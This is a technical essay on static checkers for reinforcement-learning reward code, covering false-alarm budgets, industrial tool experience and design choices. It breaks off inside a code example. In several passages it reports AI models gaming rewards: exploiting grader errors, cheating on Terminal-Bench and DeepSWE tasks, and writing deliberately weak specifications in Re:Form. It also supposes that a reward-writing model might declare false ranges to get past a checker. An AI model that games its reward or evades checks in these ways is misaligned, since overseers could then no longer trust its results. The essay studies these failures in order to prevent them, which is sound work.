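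Neither the tool's documentation nor the description of its test set, *Reward Failure Dataset*, gives a false-alarm share. The test set contains 135 documented failures and 78 well-designed rewards, with the tool's output for each, so anyone could count how often the tool raises alarms on good rewards. But that count would be weak evidence about rewards that researchers are still writing, because Sheridan encoded the entries from papers that already reported how each reward had turned out, and 66 of the 213 entries are the tool's own built-in examples.

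An older tool, DRLinter, checks the learning code around the reward, for example whether the agent ever explores. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) reports that it found 75 percent of the faults in six real programs and raised no false alarms. All six programs were faulty, so the test could not measure how often DRLinter raises alarms on correct programs.

Other static checks examine the material that graders use. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes checkers for mathematical problems written in the proof language Lean. Lean defines 2/0 as 0, so a careless problem statement can mean something its author did not intend without causing an error. The checkers report a suspicious operation unless they can prove it safe, and they produced 4,833 findings and 399 proven issues. An unproven finding may still be a real issue, so these figures don't give a false-alarm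 share either. The team used a language model to filter out false alarms.

No one appears to have published a record of which alarms from a reward checker researchers read, fixed or ignored over several months of use. Predictions about how researchers would react therefore rest on comparison with other kinds of software.

### Short code that depends on its surroundings

The grid reward is only four numbers, but whether it is valid depends on facts outside the code, such as where the food and water are. When they were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the participants' rewards were valid, compared with 47 percent when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward was valid in the first layout and invalid in the second, with the same four numbers.

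To check the grid reward, a tool would need the number of steps a trip takes and how often thirst returns, in addition to declared input ranges like those that supplied missing facts at Airbus. A simulator contains this information, but often in a separate program that would be hard to analyze statically.

Whether a reward works can also depend on the settings of the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on a reward of 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. Over 1,000 trials, the average score on the true goal was between 86,653 and 101,922 when the discount factor was 0.8, but between 4,965 and 20,234 when it was 0.99. When they ranked 5,196 rewards by performance under each setting, the two rankings were almost unrelated. A checker that reads only the reward function would give the same verdict under both settings.

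Graders for coding agents depend on even more. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for such agents, lists six ways the reward stopped reflecting the agent's work. In 2.5 percent of cases, the grader itself applied the reference solution. Other failures came from incomplete software builds or graders that needed a network connection. Finding these failures requires analyzing the whole environment, not just the function that returns the score.

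Reporting alarms mostly on changed lines worked at Google and Facebook, but it is also less effective for short code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that most generated rewards are weighted sums and that later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Changing one weight can make an unchanged term harmful, for instance by making a bonus worth more than finishing the task. A checker would therefore need to recheck the whole reward after every edit without repeating alarms the researcher had already dismissed.

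### Errors that only the author can recognize

Dividing by zero is an error in nearly every program, and Astrée's developers used the C standard to determine which operations to check. Most reward functions have no comparable specification. Of the ten papers that the driving audit examined in detail, only one fully specified its task, including the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step.

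Errors that stop the program are comparatively easy to find without static analysis. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) describes a system that runs each generated function briefly and discards it if it fails. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), which presents a similar system for Minecraft, notes that some errors appear only when the agent is playing. A static checker could help find those errors, since a short test may never reach the situation that triggers them.

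A reversed sign causes no failure, because the code is still valid. *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (2024) reports a test that turned a collision penalty into a bonus by replacing `-=` with `+=`. A language model that compared the code with a description of the task found the error. A version of Eureka, a method that revises rewards after training, only adjusted the weights, even when told in the prompt that the code contained errors. The test used a single planted error, but it shows that the comparison needs some statement of intent.

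Even a sound analyzer can lead to rewarding the wrong thing if the specification it checks is weak. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model learned to write formal specifications for programs and earned a reward when a verifier proved that the program met the specification. The model began to write specifications so weak that almost any program would meet them. Although the verifier's proofs were correct, the researchers had to add a reward for stronger specifications.

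People sometimes disagree about what the author of a reward should have wanted. In the comparison of reward-writing methods, nine of 67 trained humanoid robots earned at least 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward for tasks such as walking and crawling, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped backward earned a comparable score. The raters agreed about these robots, but across all the tasks their ratings of naturalness correlated at only 0.54, compared with 0.83 for their ratings of whether the robot had completed the task. Both raters also co-wrote the study.

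Comparisons offer a partial solution. An author who cannot define good driving can still state that a parked car is better than a crashed one, and a program can test the reward against that statement. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from the audit's eight manual checks. It adds that some of these checks, such as deciding whether a reward encourages any undesired behavior, are impractical to do by hand in a complex setting.

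### Runs that cost more than a review

At Google, an alarm competed for attention with a code review that took an hour or so. With reward code, a researcher can often start training and see what happens instead of reading a checker's alarms. In the grid task, training one agent with a deep learning method took between 3 and 11 minutes, so a researcher could find many errors that way sooner than by studying a list of alarms. Training a large language model can occupy many processors for days or weeks, so even an hour spent on alarms is little by comparison.

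The same checker could therefore annoy one researcher and save another a great deal of money. Researchers also rarely stop at one run. In a search with 40 training runs, a fault that affects all of them, such as an error in the shared environment, costs many times more than it would in a single run. A fault in one candidate wastes only that candidate's run, and the search may discard it without anyone having to find out why it failed.

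### Why training can make a missed error costlier

In most software, a bug that affects one use in 10,000 stays rare, because users have no reason to look for it. Training an agent is a search for high reward, so it can turn a rare error into a common one. The argument has four premises:

1. The reward code overpays for some behavior, and the checker has missed this.
2. The agent tries that behavior during training.
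3. The behavior earns more than the alternatives the agent has found, so training makes it more frequent.
4. Nobody stops the process before it wastes a run or produces a harmful agent.

If all four hold, the initial frequency of an error is a poor guide to how much harm it will do. Suppose the agent at first exploits an error in one of every 10,000 attempts, and each round of training doubles the odds that it does so. After 14 rounds the odds are 16,384 to 9,999, so the agent exploits the error in 62 percent of its attempts.

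The grader audit gives some evidence that deliberate search finds grader errors that ordinary use does not. Deliberate attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks, or 8 percent. Of 1,344 results checked on the public DeepSWE leaderboard, 12, or 0.9 percent, were wrong solutions that had passed. The comparison is only suggestive because the first figure counts tasks and the second counts results. The closest parallel in the industrial records is security, where attackers also search for rare errors and Facebook's engineers accepted more false alarms.

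**The agent may never reach the faulty state.** If random behavior triggers an error with probability q at each step, the chance of meeting it at least once in N steps is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If an agent acts at random, it has a 63 percent chance of encountering a one-in-a-million-step error during a run of a million steps, and a 0.1 percent chance of encountering a one-in-a-billion-step error. A single encounter may also be too little for the agent to learn from, which is another reason not to treat every missed error as a disaster. But these probabilities don't apply if each step towards the exploit also raises the reward, because the agent can then get there gradually. A reward of 1/distance creates this situation because it grows as the distance approaches zero.

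The size of the error matters too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* studies language models trained on learned rewards, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. If very large reward errors are sufficiently rare ("light-tailed"), training can still produce very useful models. If they are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some models can earn arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the original. Reward code can have heavy-tailed errors too. For example, if a distance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the reward 1/distance exceeds 1,000 one time in a thousand and 1,000,000 one time in a million.

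**Monitoring may catch the exploit.** Researchers notice obvious failures. The driving audit found no blatant loopholes in published rewards and suggests that trial and error had removed them. The Re:Form team noticed the weak specifications and changed its reward. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) also reports automatic detectors that caught 81.7 percent of the reward hacking in 15,247 training episodes, though 21.6 percent of their alarms were false.

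Stopping training early can also limit the damage. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that in many environments, training on an imperfect reward past a critical point lowers true performance. They propose a stopping rule that provably avoids this decline.

Monitoring works less well when the harm is hard to see. Human judgments of success from video correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for simple robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.26 for humanoid robots. One simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Even when monitoring catches a problem, the run has already used some of its compute.

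An exploited error may also do little lasting harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the effects of weak test suites for coding tasks. A static audit that took little compute predicted before training where wrong answers would earn rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The weak tests inflated the measured reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the researchers found no matching change on separate test problems. Replacing the tests with a much larger set removed the inflation and improved the models' abilities only slightly. Two of the models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may exploit such errors more effectively.

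The argument also applies only to errors that give too much reward. If a grader rejects a correct answer, the agent has no incentive to seek out that error, though it may learn to avoid a good solution. Ray likewise considers wrongly rejected answers undesirable but less directly connected to reward hacking than wrongly accepted ones.

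## How many false alarms a reward checker could afford

If training can turn a rare error into a common one, a reward checker should miss as few errors as possible. But a checker that misses fewer errors usually raises more false alarms. The inputs below allow a rough calculation of how many false alarms would be acceptable, although most of the inputs are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Status |
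|---|---|---|
| Time to triage one alarm | 15 minutes | developers at Tencent reported 10 to 20 minutes; assumed for reward code |
| Loss that a true alarm avoids | 24 working hours | assumed |
| Share of alarms that must be true | 70 to 90 percent | rules of thumb from Coverity and Google |
| Share of changes with an error (q) | 5 percent | assumed; researchers have measured it only for other software |
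| Share of those errors the checker detects (d) | 60 percent | assumed |
| Whether one alarm is false has no bearing on the next | yes | assumed, and probably wrong |

### The price of reading an alarm

Suppose an alarm has a chance P of being true, triage takes c hours, and a true alarm saves L hours. Reading the alarm pays when P × L is greater than c, or

P > c / L

If triaging each alarm takes 15 minutes and a true alarm saves 24 hours, the break-even threshold is 0.25/24, so about 1 percent of alarms must be true. A researcher could read 94 false alarms for every true one and still save 15 minutes.

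The threshold depends heavily on L. In the grid task that Booth and colleagues studied, training an agent took at most 11 minutes, so an alarm that saves one such run is never worth 15 minutes of triage. If a failed run wastes the equivalent of 1,000 working hours, the threshold drops to 0.025 percent. L includes only what the alarm itself saves. If the researcher would have noticed the error an hour into training anyway, L is one hour and the threshold is 25 percent. If she recognizes only half of the true alarms as real errors, the original threshold doubles to 2 percent.

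Coverity and Google wanted 70 to 90 percent of alarms to be true, not 1 percent. A formula from OpenAI helps to explain the gap. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI system that comments on code changes. They want it to show the findings that maximize

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

The last term is the damage a false alarm does beyond the time spent checking it. Trębacz and colleagues give no values for the terms. If triage takes 15 minutes and each true alarm saves 24 hours, a checker needs 90 percent true alarms to break even only if each false alarm does about 214 hours of damage. It needs 70 percent if the damage is about 55 hours.

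No one spends 214 hours on a false alarm, but a researcher who stops trusting the checker and gives up on it also loses everything it would have found later. Suppose it would have found 30 more errors and saved 720 hours. If a false alarm makes her 8 percentage points more likely to give up, the expected loss is about 58 hours, enough to justify Coverity's 30 percent mark. To justify Google's 10 percent limit, a false alarm would have to make her 30 points more likely to give up, which seems too much for a single false alarm, except perhaps one of the first few.

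Another reason for the gap is that the 1 percent threshold holds only if people read the ninetieth alarm as carefully as the first. If 1 percent of alarms are true, the first 20 have an 82 percent chance of all being false. Most people would therefore spend five hours on those 20 without any sign that the checker works. Those who continued might dismiss the first true alarm because every alarm before it had been false. Coverity's developers had seen users miss true errors in this way at much lower shares of false alarms.

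OpenAI's results suggest that a tool can succeed even when far fewer than 90 percent of its alarms are useful. Programmers change their code after 52.7 percent of the system's comments. The other 47 percent are effective false positives by Google's definition, which is almost five times Google's limit. Yet OpenAI runs the system on every change proposed to its own code, and over 80 percent of the reactions to its comments are positive. The team that built the system reported these figures, and the people who react to comments may not be typical.

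### How rarely correct code may set off an alarm

Suppose a group makes 1,000 changes to its reward code. With q = 5 percent, 50 of them contain an error, and with d = 60 percent, the checker detects 30. If 90 percent of alarms must be true, it can raise only 3.3 false alarms on the 950 correct changes, a clean-change alarm rate of 0.35 percent. If 80 percent must be true, it can raise 7.5, or 0.79 percent. In general, if p is the wanted share of true alarms (the earlier formula used this letter for the share of faulty changes), then

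clean-change alarm rate ≤ q·d·(1 − p) / (p·(1 − q))

These limits are strict. If the checker raised an alarm on just 2 percent of correct changes, 39 percent of its alarms would be false. The cost threshold, however, sets no limit here, because even if the checker raised an alarm on every correct change, 3 percent of its alarms would be true, which is more than the 1 percent needed.

The calculation depends on q, which nobody has measured for reward code. For ordinary software, researchers have labeled many thousands of changes, counting a change as faulty if they could trace a later bug fix back to it. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025) reports that 8 percent of changes were faulty in the Qt project and 13 percent in OpenStack. *KG-Commit* (2026) reports 29 percent across 11 Apache projects, with a range from 14 percent for Camel to 62 percent for Hive.

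Part of this spread may come from labeling errors. *Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction via Bi-modal Change Representation Learning* (2024) warns that the usual automatic labeling method mislabels many changes because developers often mix a bug fix with unrelated edits. It instead uses data based on manual labels, in which 8.5 percent of 27,319 changes to 21 Java projects are faulty. *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) corrects labels on changes that only reorganized code and finds nearly the same share, 8.8 percent. Individual projects range from 1.8 to 19.3 percent.

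The next table shows how the limit on the clean-change alarm rate varies with q if the checker detects 60 percent of errors:

| Share of changes with an error | Basis | Limit if 90% of alarms must be true | Limit if 80% must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | lowest of the 21 Java projects | 0.12% | 0.27% |
| 5% | assumption | 0.35% | 0.79% |
| 8.5% | all 21 Java projects | 0.62% | 1.4% |
| 13% | OpenStack | 1.0% | 2.2% |
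| 29% | 11 Apache projects | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| 62% | Hive | 11% | 24% |

The limits for error rates of 1.8 and 62 percent differ by a factor of about 90, so a group can't tell how accurate its checker needs to be without knowing its own error rate.

Error rates for graders are often high, but they describe whole tasks rather than changes. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three AI models tried to cheat on 1,860 command-line terminal tasks for agents. They succeeded on 22 percent of all tasks and on 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. The rate also depends on which model is trying to cheat. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports that on 22.4 percent of 49 tasks, one model passed the tests with a solution that behaved differently from the reference. A stronger model did so on 57.8 percent. A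 weakness that is harmless with one agent can therefore matter with the next, even if nobody changes the grader.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes one large training run with 147 environments. The team audited the environments before training but still merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. In 60 environments, some form of the reference answer had been leaking to the model. These counts suggest that errors are common in such code, but q can't be calculated from them because the number of changes that introduced the errors is unknown.

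Rewards written by language models have shown high error rates too. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* measured how often rewards generated by a 2023 GPT-4 model failed to run. The failure rate was 6 percent for a method that had the model only set the weights of existing reward terms, and 48 percent for one that had it write the whole function in a single attempt.

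A high error rate raises the limit on false alarms only if the checker can detect the errors. In the grid task, 53 percent of the experts' rewards were wrong, but mostly in ways that a checker could not recognize without knowing the task. If the checker detected 5 percent of these errors, the limit for keeping 90 percent of alarms true would be 0.63 percent, about the same as for the Java projects. The limit falls to 0.12 percent if 5 percent of rewards are wrong (q) and the checker detects 20 percent of the errors (d), which is the highest detection rate that Coverity's architect thought his analyzer achieved.

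All of the checker's rules share this limit. The released reward checker goodhart has 19 rules about the reward itself. If they divided a limit of 0.35 percent equally, each could raise one false alarm per 5,400 correct changes. A single rule that raised one per 300 would use nearly all of the limit.

### The first three alarms

*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* reports that Coverity's users tended to dismiss the tool if about the first three alarms were false. If a share s of alarms is false and alarms are independent, the chance that the first three are all false is s³.

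People can also lose patience later. The Shape of Code blog post *Two models of developer response to false positive warnings* (2010) considers a developer who stops after a fixed number of false alarms in a row, at any point. If she stops after three, she reads on average 1/s³ − 1 true alarms first, where s is the probability that an alarm is false.

| False-alarm share | First three all false | Three in a row among the first 20 | True alarms read before stopping |
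|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 999 |
| 20% | 0.8% | 11% | 124 |
| 30% | 2.7% | 31% | 36 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 79% | 7 |
| 80% | 51% | over 99% | 1 |

For such a reader, an increase in false alarms from 10 to 30 percent cuts the number of errors she learns about by a factor of 28. This could explain why companies set much stricter limits on false alarms than the effort of triage would require.

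The other model in the post describes a more forgiving developer, who adds a point for each true alarm, subtracts one for each false alarm, and stops when the total falls below zero. With 25 percent false alarms, she has about a 67 percent chance of never stopping. The chance is 89 percent with 10 percent false alarms and 57 percent with 30 percent. Shape of Code gives 50 percent for the 25 percent case, but that figure is for a stricter developer, who stops whenever true alarms do not outnumber false ones. The post tests neither model on real developers.

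Assuming that false alarms are independent probably underestimates how often a group's first few alarms are all false. At Airbus, two fixes removed 456 of 467 alarms, so most of them had a few common causes. Suppose a reward checker misreads the settings format of one research group in ten, so that all its alarms there are false, and makes no mistakes elsewhere. If every group gets the same number of alarms, 10 percent of all alarms are false. But the first three alarms are all false for one group in ten, compared with one in a thousand if false alarms were independent.

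### What a small team can measure

Google gets thousands of clicks a day on Tricorder's alarms, while a research group may see a few alarms a week. If 2 of the group's first 20 alarms are false, the observed rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 percent. The true rate could be well within Google's 10 percent limit for review comments or above the rate at which Coverity saw problems.

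To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 10 percent of a checker's alarms are false, a group would need to see 29 true alarms in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5 percent. With the assumed values of q and d, a group that makes 100 changes a week would get about 3.3 alarms a week and need nine weeks to collect 29, while a group that makes 20 changes a week would need ten months. Most good checkers would fail this test anyway, since even a checker with only 5 percent false alarms has a 23 percent chance of producing 29 true ones in a row.

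Triage mistakes can also make a checker look less accurate than it is. If researchers wrongly label one in ten true alarms as false, a checker that never raises a false alarm will appear to have a false-alarm share of 10 percent.

The clean-change alarm rate is easier to measure because every correct change counts, including those without an alarm. A group can take old changes it believes are correct and run the checker on them. If the checker raises no false alarms on a set of about 850 changes, the rate is below 0.35 percent with 95 percent confidence. A set of about 380 is enough to show that the rate is below 0.79 percent. Someone still has to review each alarm, because an old change may contain an error that nobody has noticed. The test also doesn't measure how many errors the checker misses, and old changes may be a poor guide to new projects.

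### Provisional budgets for three uses

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm interrupts and who reads it. The limits below are judgments based on the calculations above and the industrial results, and no one has tested them on researchers.

| Use of the checker | False-alarm share | Number of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a training run | no known false alarms | one is enough to block the run |
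| Commenting during code review | aim for 10%, revise a rule above 20% | up to 3 per change |
| Specialist audit before an expensive run | up to 80% | up to 32 per reward program |

**Blocking a run** allows the fewest false alarms because each one stops work that should go ahead. A researcher who starts a job on Friday evening may find on Monday that it never ran. Even if she loses 24 hours, as much as a true alarm saves, only 51 percent of alarms would need to be true, counting just the time spent reading alarms and the time lost to false ones. But she can probably bypass the checker, and after a false block or two she may do so every time. Google likewise accepts no effective false positives from checks that stop a build.

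A small group cannot confirm such accuracy by counting, because showing that fewer than 1 percent of alarms are false takes 299 true alarms in a row. Blocking is suitable only for errors that the checker can demonstrate, for example by giving a permitted input that makes the reward infinite.

Companies such as Meta sometimes accept much cruder blocking. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes a model that estimates how likely a code change is to cause a severe incident. Holding back the riskiest 5 percent of changes would have caught 18.7 percent of these incidents, and holding back half would have caught 84.6 percent. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* gives a newer example, in which flagging 10 percent of changes catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. If 1 percent of changes caused an incident (an invented figure), 94 percent of the flagged changes would be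 harmless. Meta originally built its risk scoring to let low-risk changes through during code freezes, when it would otherwise block every change. A reward checker with that accuracy could select runs for a second look, but it should not routinely decide which runs may start.

A stricter filter makes more sense when a program writes the rewards and no person reads the alarms. CARD, one of the methods compared in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, keeps recordings of earlier attempts at a task and skips training on any new reward that doesn't score the successful attempts above the failed ones. A false alarm then leads to another request to the language model and may discard a good reward, but it doesn't make anyone trust the filter less. CARD used about a tenth of the other methods' training steps and performed worse, though by less than that difference would suggest. Since it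 also trains on one reward per round instead of eight, the comparison doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

**Comments during review** can include some false alarms, because the author can ignore them. Under the assumed error and detection rates, a group that makes 100 changes a week would get about three true alarms a week. It would also get a false one every three weeks if 10 percent of alarms were false, or every nine days or so if 20 percent were. Ten percent is a sensible target for a new checker, which has to keep users' trust through its first three alarms. The cap of three alarms per change is a guess, meant to keep one misunderstanding from filling a whole review. Since a small group can't measure the false-alarm share precisely, it should look for the cause of each false alarm instead of waiting for the rate to cross a limit.

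**A specialist audit** is limited mainly by reading time. At 15 minutes per alarm, an auditor can read 32 in an eight-hour day. If 80 percent are false, the auditor can expect to find about six real errors. If 95 percent are false, there is a 19 percent chance that the auditor will find none that day. Tencent's reviewers work through alarms of which at least 76 percent are false, and Meta's engineers answered questions about generated tests when 80 percent of the failures were false alarms.

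However, high stakes alone may not make people willing to tolerate false alarms. Christakis and Bird asked developers at Microsoft when they would be most willing to deal with them. Fifty-five percent chose cases where a false alarm is easy to recognize, and the others chose critical code. The budget therefore assumes an auditor whose job is to look for errors and who can dismiss most false alarms quickly.

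A run with many graders needs more than one day of review. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. That averages about 33 minutes per task across all 731, so one person would get through about 15 tasks in a working day.

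## Design choices the records favor for a reward checker

A checker that comments on every change is useful only if it raises few false alarms, while one that supports an audit before an expensive run can raise many and still be useful. Most design decisions therefore depend on who reads the alarms and how much a run costs.

### Soundness and the language of the reward

The records support reporting only likely errors by default. A sound checker gives a proof only if a group resolves every alarm, as Airbus did, and groups that don't will just get a longer list of alarms. But a researcher learns little when an unsound checker raises no alarm, which matters if the run will occupy many processors for weeks. A sound analysis therefore makes sense for a few kinds of error, if somebody has the job of resolving every alarm.

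Investigating an alarm should be easier for a reward checker than it was at Airbus, because a reward function is often short enough to analyze whole. Each analysis at Airbus took six hours, so Delmas and Souyris copied the code behind an alarm into a small program, declared the ranges of its inputs and experimented on that program instead. This method isn't fully reliable, because a true alarm can disappear in the small program.

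A sound analysis of arbitrary Python would raise too many alarms, because Python code can replace functions and change the types of values while it runs. The alternative is to analyze only a restricted family of rewards, such as arithmetic on numbers with known ranges. Some reward code already has to stay within limits. In *MLREF* (2026), a language model writes the rewards, and its prompt requires code that works with TorchScript, a subset of Python with fixed types. *Anchor* (2026) goes further. It scores agents that plan in business software with a fixed catalog of named checks, and a formula turns the results into a reward. The formula starts from

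c = 100 × constraint checks passed / constraint checks that applied

If c is below 100, the reward is at most a quarter of c. Only an agent that passes every applicable constraint also gets credit for the quality of its plan and its documentation.

Even this formula would cause alarms. The divisor is zero if no constraint check applies to a task, so the author would have to declare that at least one always does. If up to eight checks can apply, an analyzer that keeps separate ranges for the number of checks passed and the number applicable must allow for eight passes out of one applicable check. That gives c = 800 and a false alarm about an excessive reward. To avoid it, the analyzer must record that the number passed never exceeds the number applicable. Analyzing Airbus's message-conversion program required a similar fact about two numbers.

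Most graders for language models would not fit such a family, since they parse text and start other programs. Simple pattern checks can handle them because these checks don't need to follow all of the code. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) applies 29 such checks, including two for unsafe divisions and three for outputs outside their limits, to control programs written by a language model. A reward checker should therefore run simple checks on any Python code and analyze ranges only where the code allows it. It should also list the lines it could not analyze, or researchers will assume those lines are safe.

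### What declared ranges cost

A range analysis needs facts about the simulator, and the reward's author is the obvious person to supply them. In Christakis and Bird's survey at Microsoft, 79 percent of developers were willing to add at least one kind of specification to their code, such as assertions, to get better results. The other 21 percent would write none or did not know what such specifications were. Christakis and Bird conclude that analyzers should use annotations but not require them.

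People who are willing to declare units can still get them wrong. In *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden*, Ore, Elbaum and colleagues showed 71 programmers unfamiliar robotics code and asked them to choose a variable's physical unit, such as meters per second, from a list. They chose correctly 51 percent of the time, and a correct answer took 136 seconds on average. At that speed, three declarations take about seven minutes, less than the 15 minutes it might take to triage one false alarm. The accuracy is more worrying than the time, but reward authors should do better because they know their own simulators, whereas three quarters of the participants had less than a year's experience with robots or similar systems.

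A tool could suggest the annotations. In the same experiment, a correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73 percent and a wrong one lowered it to 28 percent, so suggestions help on average only if more than about half of them are right. *SA4U* (2022), a paper on errors with physical units, describes tools that derive likely facts about a program from test runs. Deriving ranges this way is risky. If the robot never quite reaches the goal during the test, the tool might suggest that `distance_to_goal` lies between 0.03 and 1.8, and a researcher who accepts that range would remove a true alarm.

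Deriving some annotations from others is safer. *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* (2020) reports that this cut the work of annotating small Fortran programs by about 80 percent. But derivation cannot supply every fact. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024), which includes a case study of a weather model, notes that annotating code requires knowing what the programmer intended, and that the documentation is often incomplete.

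Colleagues may not notice a wrong declaration either. In *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026), an eye-tracking study, developers seldom looked at the type annotations in TypeScript code, and the annotations did not help them understand code or locate bugs. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Python 3 Types in the Wild* (2022) describes a study in which only 15 percent of 2,678 Python repositories passed the type checker mypy, though some of the failures may have been false alarms. A reward checker should therefore request a range only when it would show whether an alarm is real, and a program should test the declared ranges whenever the simulator runs.

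### When to report and what to hide

Google and Facebook had the most success with alarms shown during code review, but many researchers edit a reward and start training without any review. For them, the closest equivalent is the command that starts a run. An alarm then reaches the person who edited the reward while she is still thinking about it. It must come quickly, because 21 percent of the Microsoft developers would wait only seconds for results and another 53 percent only minutes. The group can do slower analysis when it is preparing an expensive run.

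No check before training can find everything. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that removing known leaks from coding environments, such as solutions left in the version history, made several of the environments less rewarding to exploit. It warns that as agents improve, they may still discover unanticipated shortcuts, so researchers also need to monitor training.

Hiding old alarms made sense for Coverity's customers because their old code had run for years without much trouble. Past training is weaker evidence that a reward is correct, because the agent may have been too weak to find an error or may have found one without anyone noticing. The checker should therefore report errors in unchanged lines too, and hide only alarms that someone has dismissed with a reason. For example, if the reason is that `target_speed` never falls below 0.5, the alarm should return when that setting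 changes.

### Alarms that a researcher can reproduce

Coverity dropped some checkers because users could not follow the explanations, while Infer reports errors with dozens of steps. A reward checker can avoid long explanations because a reward function is usually quick to run. The checker can show input values that make the reward fail, and the researcher can try them without retracing the analysis.

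*Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents RANUM, a tool that checks neural networks using declared ranges for their values. In one example, two inputs, their weights and the biases all lie between −10 and 10, so the weighted sums with biases added lie between −210 and 210. The next operation turns these sums into values from 0 to 1, and the program then takes their logarithm. RANUM raises an alarm because a value could be 0, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. It then searches for specific inputs and weights that produce a 0. In tests on 63 real network designs, such searches always succeeded.

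These values show that the calculation can fail, but not that training would produce such weights. RANUM also looks for a training example that leads to those weights, and it found one in 93 percent of cases. A reward checker has the same difficulty with states that the simulator may never reach. Still, an input that makes the reward infinite is much easier to judge than a list of 60 steps.

A reward checker can use analysis as deep as it needs to rule out an alarm, since nobody has to follow that reasoning. An alarm shown to the reward's author should come with a reproducible input or an explanation of one or two sentences. Alarms with neither can go to specialists.

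### Who may switch a check off

Google lets whole projects choose additional analyzers but does not let individuals hide alarms. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, about 70 analyzers were optional in January 2018, and 2,500 projects had turned on at least one. Some teams also wanted certain checks to block changes, usually checks that raised no false alarms and were written for the team's own small programming language. This is another argument for a restricted reward language.

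A research group could keep the checker's settings in the same repository as the reward, so that everyone sees the same alarms and any change to the settings. The group also needs a way to make exceptions, because a low crash penalty, for example, may be deliberate early in training. A note on the relevant line giving the reason would be enough. Of the Microsoft developers who suppressed alarms with code annotations, 76 percent liked the method. The checker's maintainers should be able to suspend a bad rule for everyone, as Google does.

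If a language model writes the reward, the model should not be able to suppress alarms or declare ranges. Declaring a false range may be the easiest way to pass the check, just as writing weak specifications was the easiest way to earn the reward in Re:Form.

### Two coherent designs

These choices fit together in two ways:

| | Explainable checks | Range analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Code it accepts | any Python | arithmetic on numbers with known ranges |
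| What it looks for | patterns that are usually errors | every division by zero and every value outside its limits |
| What the author supplies | nothing | ranges for simulator variables |
| When it runs | at review or at the start of a run | before expensive training |
| Who reads the alarms | the author of the change | whoever is responsible for the run |
| What happens to an alarm | the author may dismiss it | someone must resolve it |
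| What no alarm means | very little | none of these errors, if the declared ranges are right |

*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses explainable checks in a pipeline that produces training tasks for agents that operate ordinary computer programs. One language model writes the reward code, and a static scan rejects it if it matches any of six patterns. For example, the code may not set `chart_verified = True` without checking the chart, or give points just because a file exists. After a match, the model receives the pattern as feedback and tries again. The rule about files would be wrong for a task that only requires an empty file, but the model would respond to that false alarm by trying again, so it wouldn't wear out a person's patience.

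The scan is only a first filter. To pass this stage, a task also needed a reward of 0 in the starting state and 1 in a correctly finished state. Later stages still rejected roughly 4,400 of about 36,500 tasks (12 percent), although many of these were ambiguous, impossible or too easy and did not have faulty rewards.

Explainable checks suit groups that change their rewards often and train for minutes or hours. Of the two designs, only explainable checks can handle most graders. Range analysis suits a robot reward made of formulas, when a run is expensive enough to justify an engineer's time. For a task like the grid experiment, which trains in a few minutes, it may not be worth setting up either one.

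One tool could offer both, since they can share the code that reads the reward and the record of dismissed alarms. It would show the reward's author only alarms from reliable rules and list the rest for the person who approves expensive runs. A rule could move from that list to the author's comments once it proved reliable, as Facebook did with Zoncolan. In a small group, the same person may read the comments while editing and the list before a big run. The tool would have to make clear that a lack of alarms in the author's comments does not show that the reward is correct.

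The subject of an alarm can also determine who should read it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a division among models during training. Some examine tasks that no attempt has solved, to find out whether the task is hard or its environment or grader is broken. Others examine successful attempts for signs of exploiting gaps in the tests. In a robotics group, an alarm about `target_speed` might go to whoever maintains the simulator's settings.

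### The robot reward under both designs

The robot reward adds `1 / distance_to_goal`, `speed / target_speed` and a bonus of 1 for each touch of the object. A pattern check that reports every unguarded division would raise two alarms, one of them false. A narrower rule could report only divisions by a distance, which it would recognize by the variable's name or the function that computes it. Since the distance to a goal is zero when the agent succeeds, most of these alarms should be true. The author would see something like this:

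```text
reward.py, line 2:  closeness = 1 / distance_to_goal

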